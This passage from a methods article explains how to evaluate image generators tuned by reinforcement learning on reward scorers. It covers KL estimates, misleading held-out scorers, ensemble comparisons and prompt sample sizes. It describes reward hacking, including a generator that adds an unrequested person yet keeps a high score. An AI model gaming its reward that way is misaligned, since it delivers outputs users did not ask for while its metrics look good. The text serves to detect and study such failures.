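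Developers should measure variety separately, which takes little extra compute with group methods. The FLUX.2 runs generated 24 images for each prompt at every training step, so one pass of these images through an embedding model is enough to track the average distance between same-prompt images throughout training. The developer should repeat the measurement at the end with the settings users will get, since these can differ from the training settings. The FLUX.2 runs trained on small images made in 10 sampling steps, whereas the finished generator uses 50.

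The most informative comparison is with a generator tuned on the best single scorer that has moved equally far from the base model. This requires an estimate of the KL divergence. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, estimate how much more likely an image is under one generator than another by comparing their prediction errors after adding noise to the image. Averaging that estimate over the tuned generator's own images gives

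KL( p ‖ p_base ) ≈ c · average of ( ‖v_base − target‖² − ‖v_tuned − target‖² )

where each v is a network's prediction, the target is the correct prediction, and c is a constant. Because c depends on how the developer weights the noise levels, the result can only compare runs that start from the same generator and use the same weighting. It also has to use the original base model. Many fast methods, DiffusionNFT among them, update their reference model as they train, and Zhu and colleagues point out that a reference that follows too closely lets the generator drift step by step. A distance from that reference can stay small while the distance from the base model grows.

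Someone also has to look at the images, and failures are more useful to examine than a random sample. The audit of 205 cases found both hacks after the judges' totals had favoured the generator. Kao and colleagues tuned a generator on HPSv3 and used a prompt for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps, the generator added an unrequested person, and the image still got a high HPSv3 score. Sorting images by the gap between the trained score and the held-out score is a quick way to find such cases.

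### How a test can mislead

A held-out scorer from the same family as the tuning scorer can favor the wrong generator. When Shen, Yuan and colleagues tuned BrushNet on HPSv2, its average HPSv3 score on BrushBench rose from 5.75 to 5.98. Tuning on PickScore left it at 5.75. A developer who held out HPSv3 would have chosen the generator tuned on HPSv2, but GPT-4 graded the one tuned on PickScore higher. On EditBench, tuning on HPSv2 raised the HPSv3 score more than tuning on HPSv3 did. HPSv2 and HPSv3 have different backbones, so a new backbone alone doesn't make a scorer independent. GPT-4 is also a model, but in a separate check it agreed with human raters on 86% of inpainting pairs, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore.

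Comparing runs after equal numbers of steps can make an ensemble look safer than it is. Recall that the mean of four uncorrelated standardised scores has half the spread of each one. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and t measures the amount of training as before, then

KL( p ‖ p_base ) = t² s² / 2

so after the same training, the ensemble's generator has moved only a quarter as far as one tuned on a single scorer, which is how far that one had moved at the halfway point. Flow-GRPO rescales the combined reward and removes this difference in spread, though scorers that disagree can still slow the training. The remedy is to save checkpoints throughout both runs and plot the held-out score and the variety measure against KL instead of steps. If the ensemble's curve is no higher at any given distance, the ensemble has only slowed the tuning.

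A test with too few prompts can miss a generator's failure to follow requested styles. Suppose 5% of prompts name a non-photographic style, and the tuned generator ignores it in a third of those. A check with 20 ordinary prompts would miss the problem entirely about 71% of the time, and one with 200 prompts about 3% of the time. Kao and colleagues' benchmark results may be an example. After they tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3, the generator's style score on the UniGenBench++ benchmark fell from 87.6 to 81.2 with short prompts and from 91.7 to 82.7 with long ones. On the TIIF benchmark, it rose from 70.0 to 76.7 with short prompts and fell from 63.3 to 56.7 with long ones. Nearly all the TIIF style scores are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that each is based on about 30 test items, so two items could account for either change.

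More raters don't make up for too few prompts. In Kao and colleagues' user study, 30 people chose among images from four generators for 20 prompts, and picked the one tuned on the learned criteria 44.8% of the time, with a reported margin of about four points. That margin treats the 600 votes as independent and ignores the chance that another 20 prompts would have given a different result. To detect a style that the images share, a developer needs several hundred prompts, including many that name a particular style, and only a few images for each.
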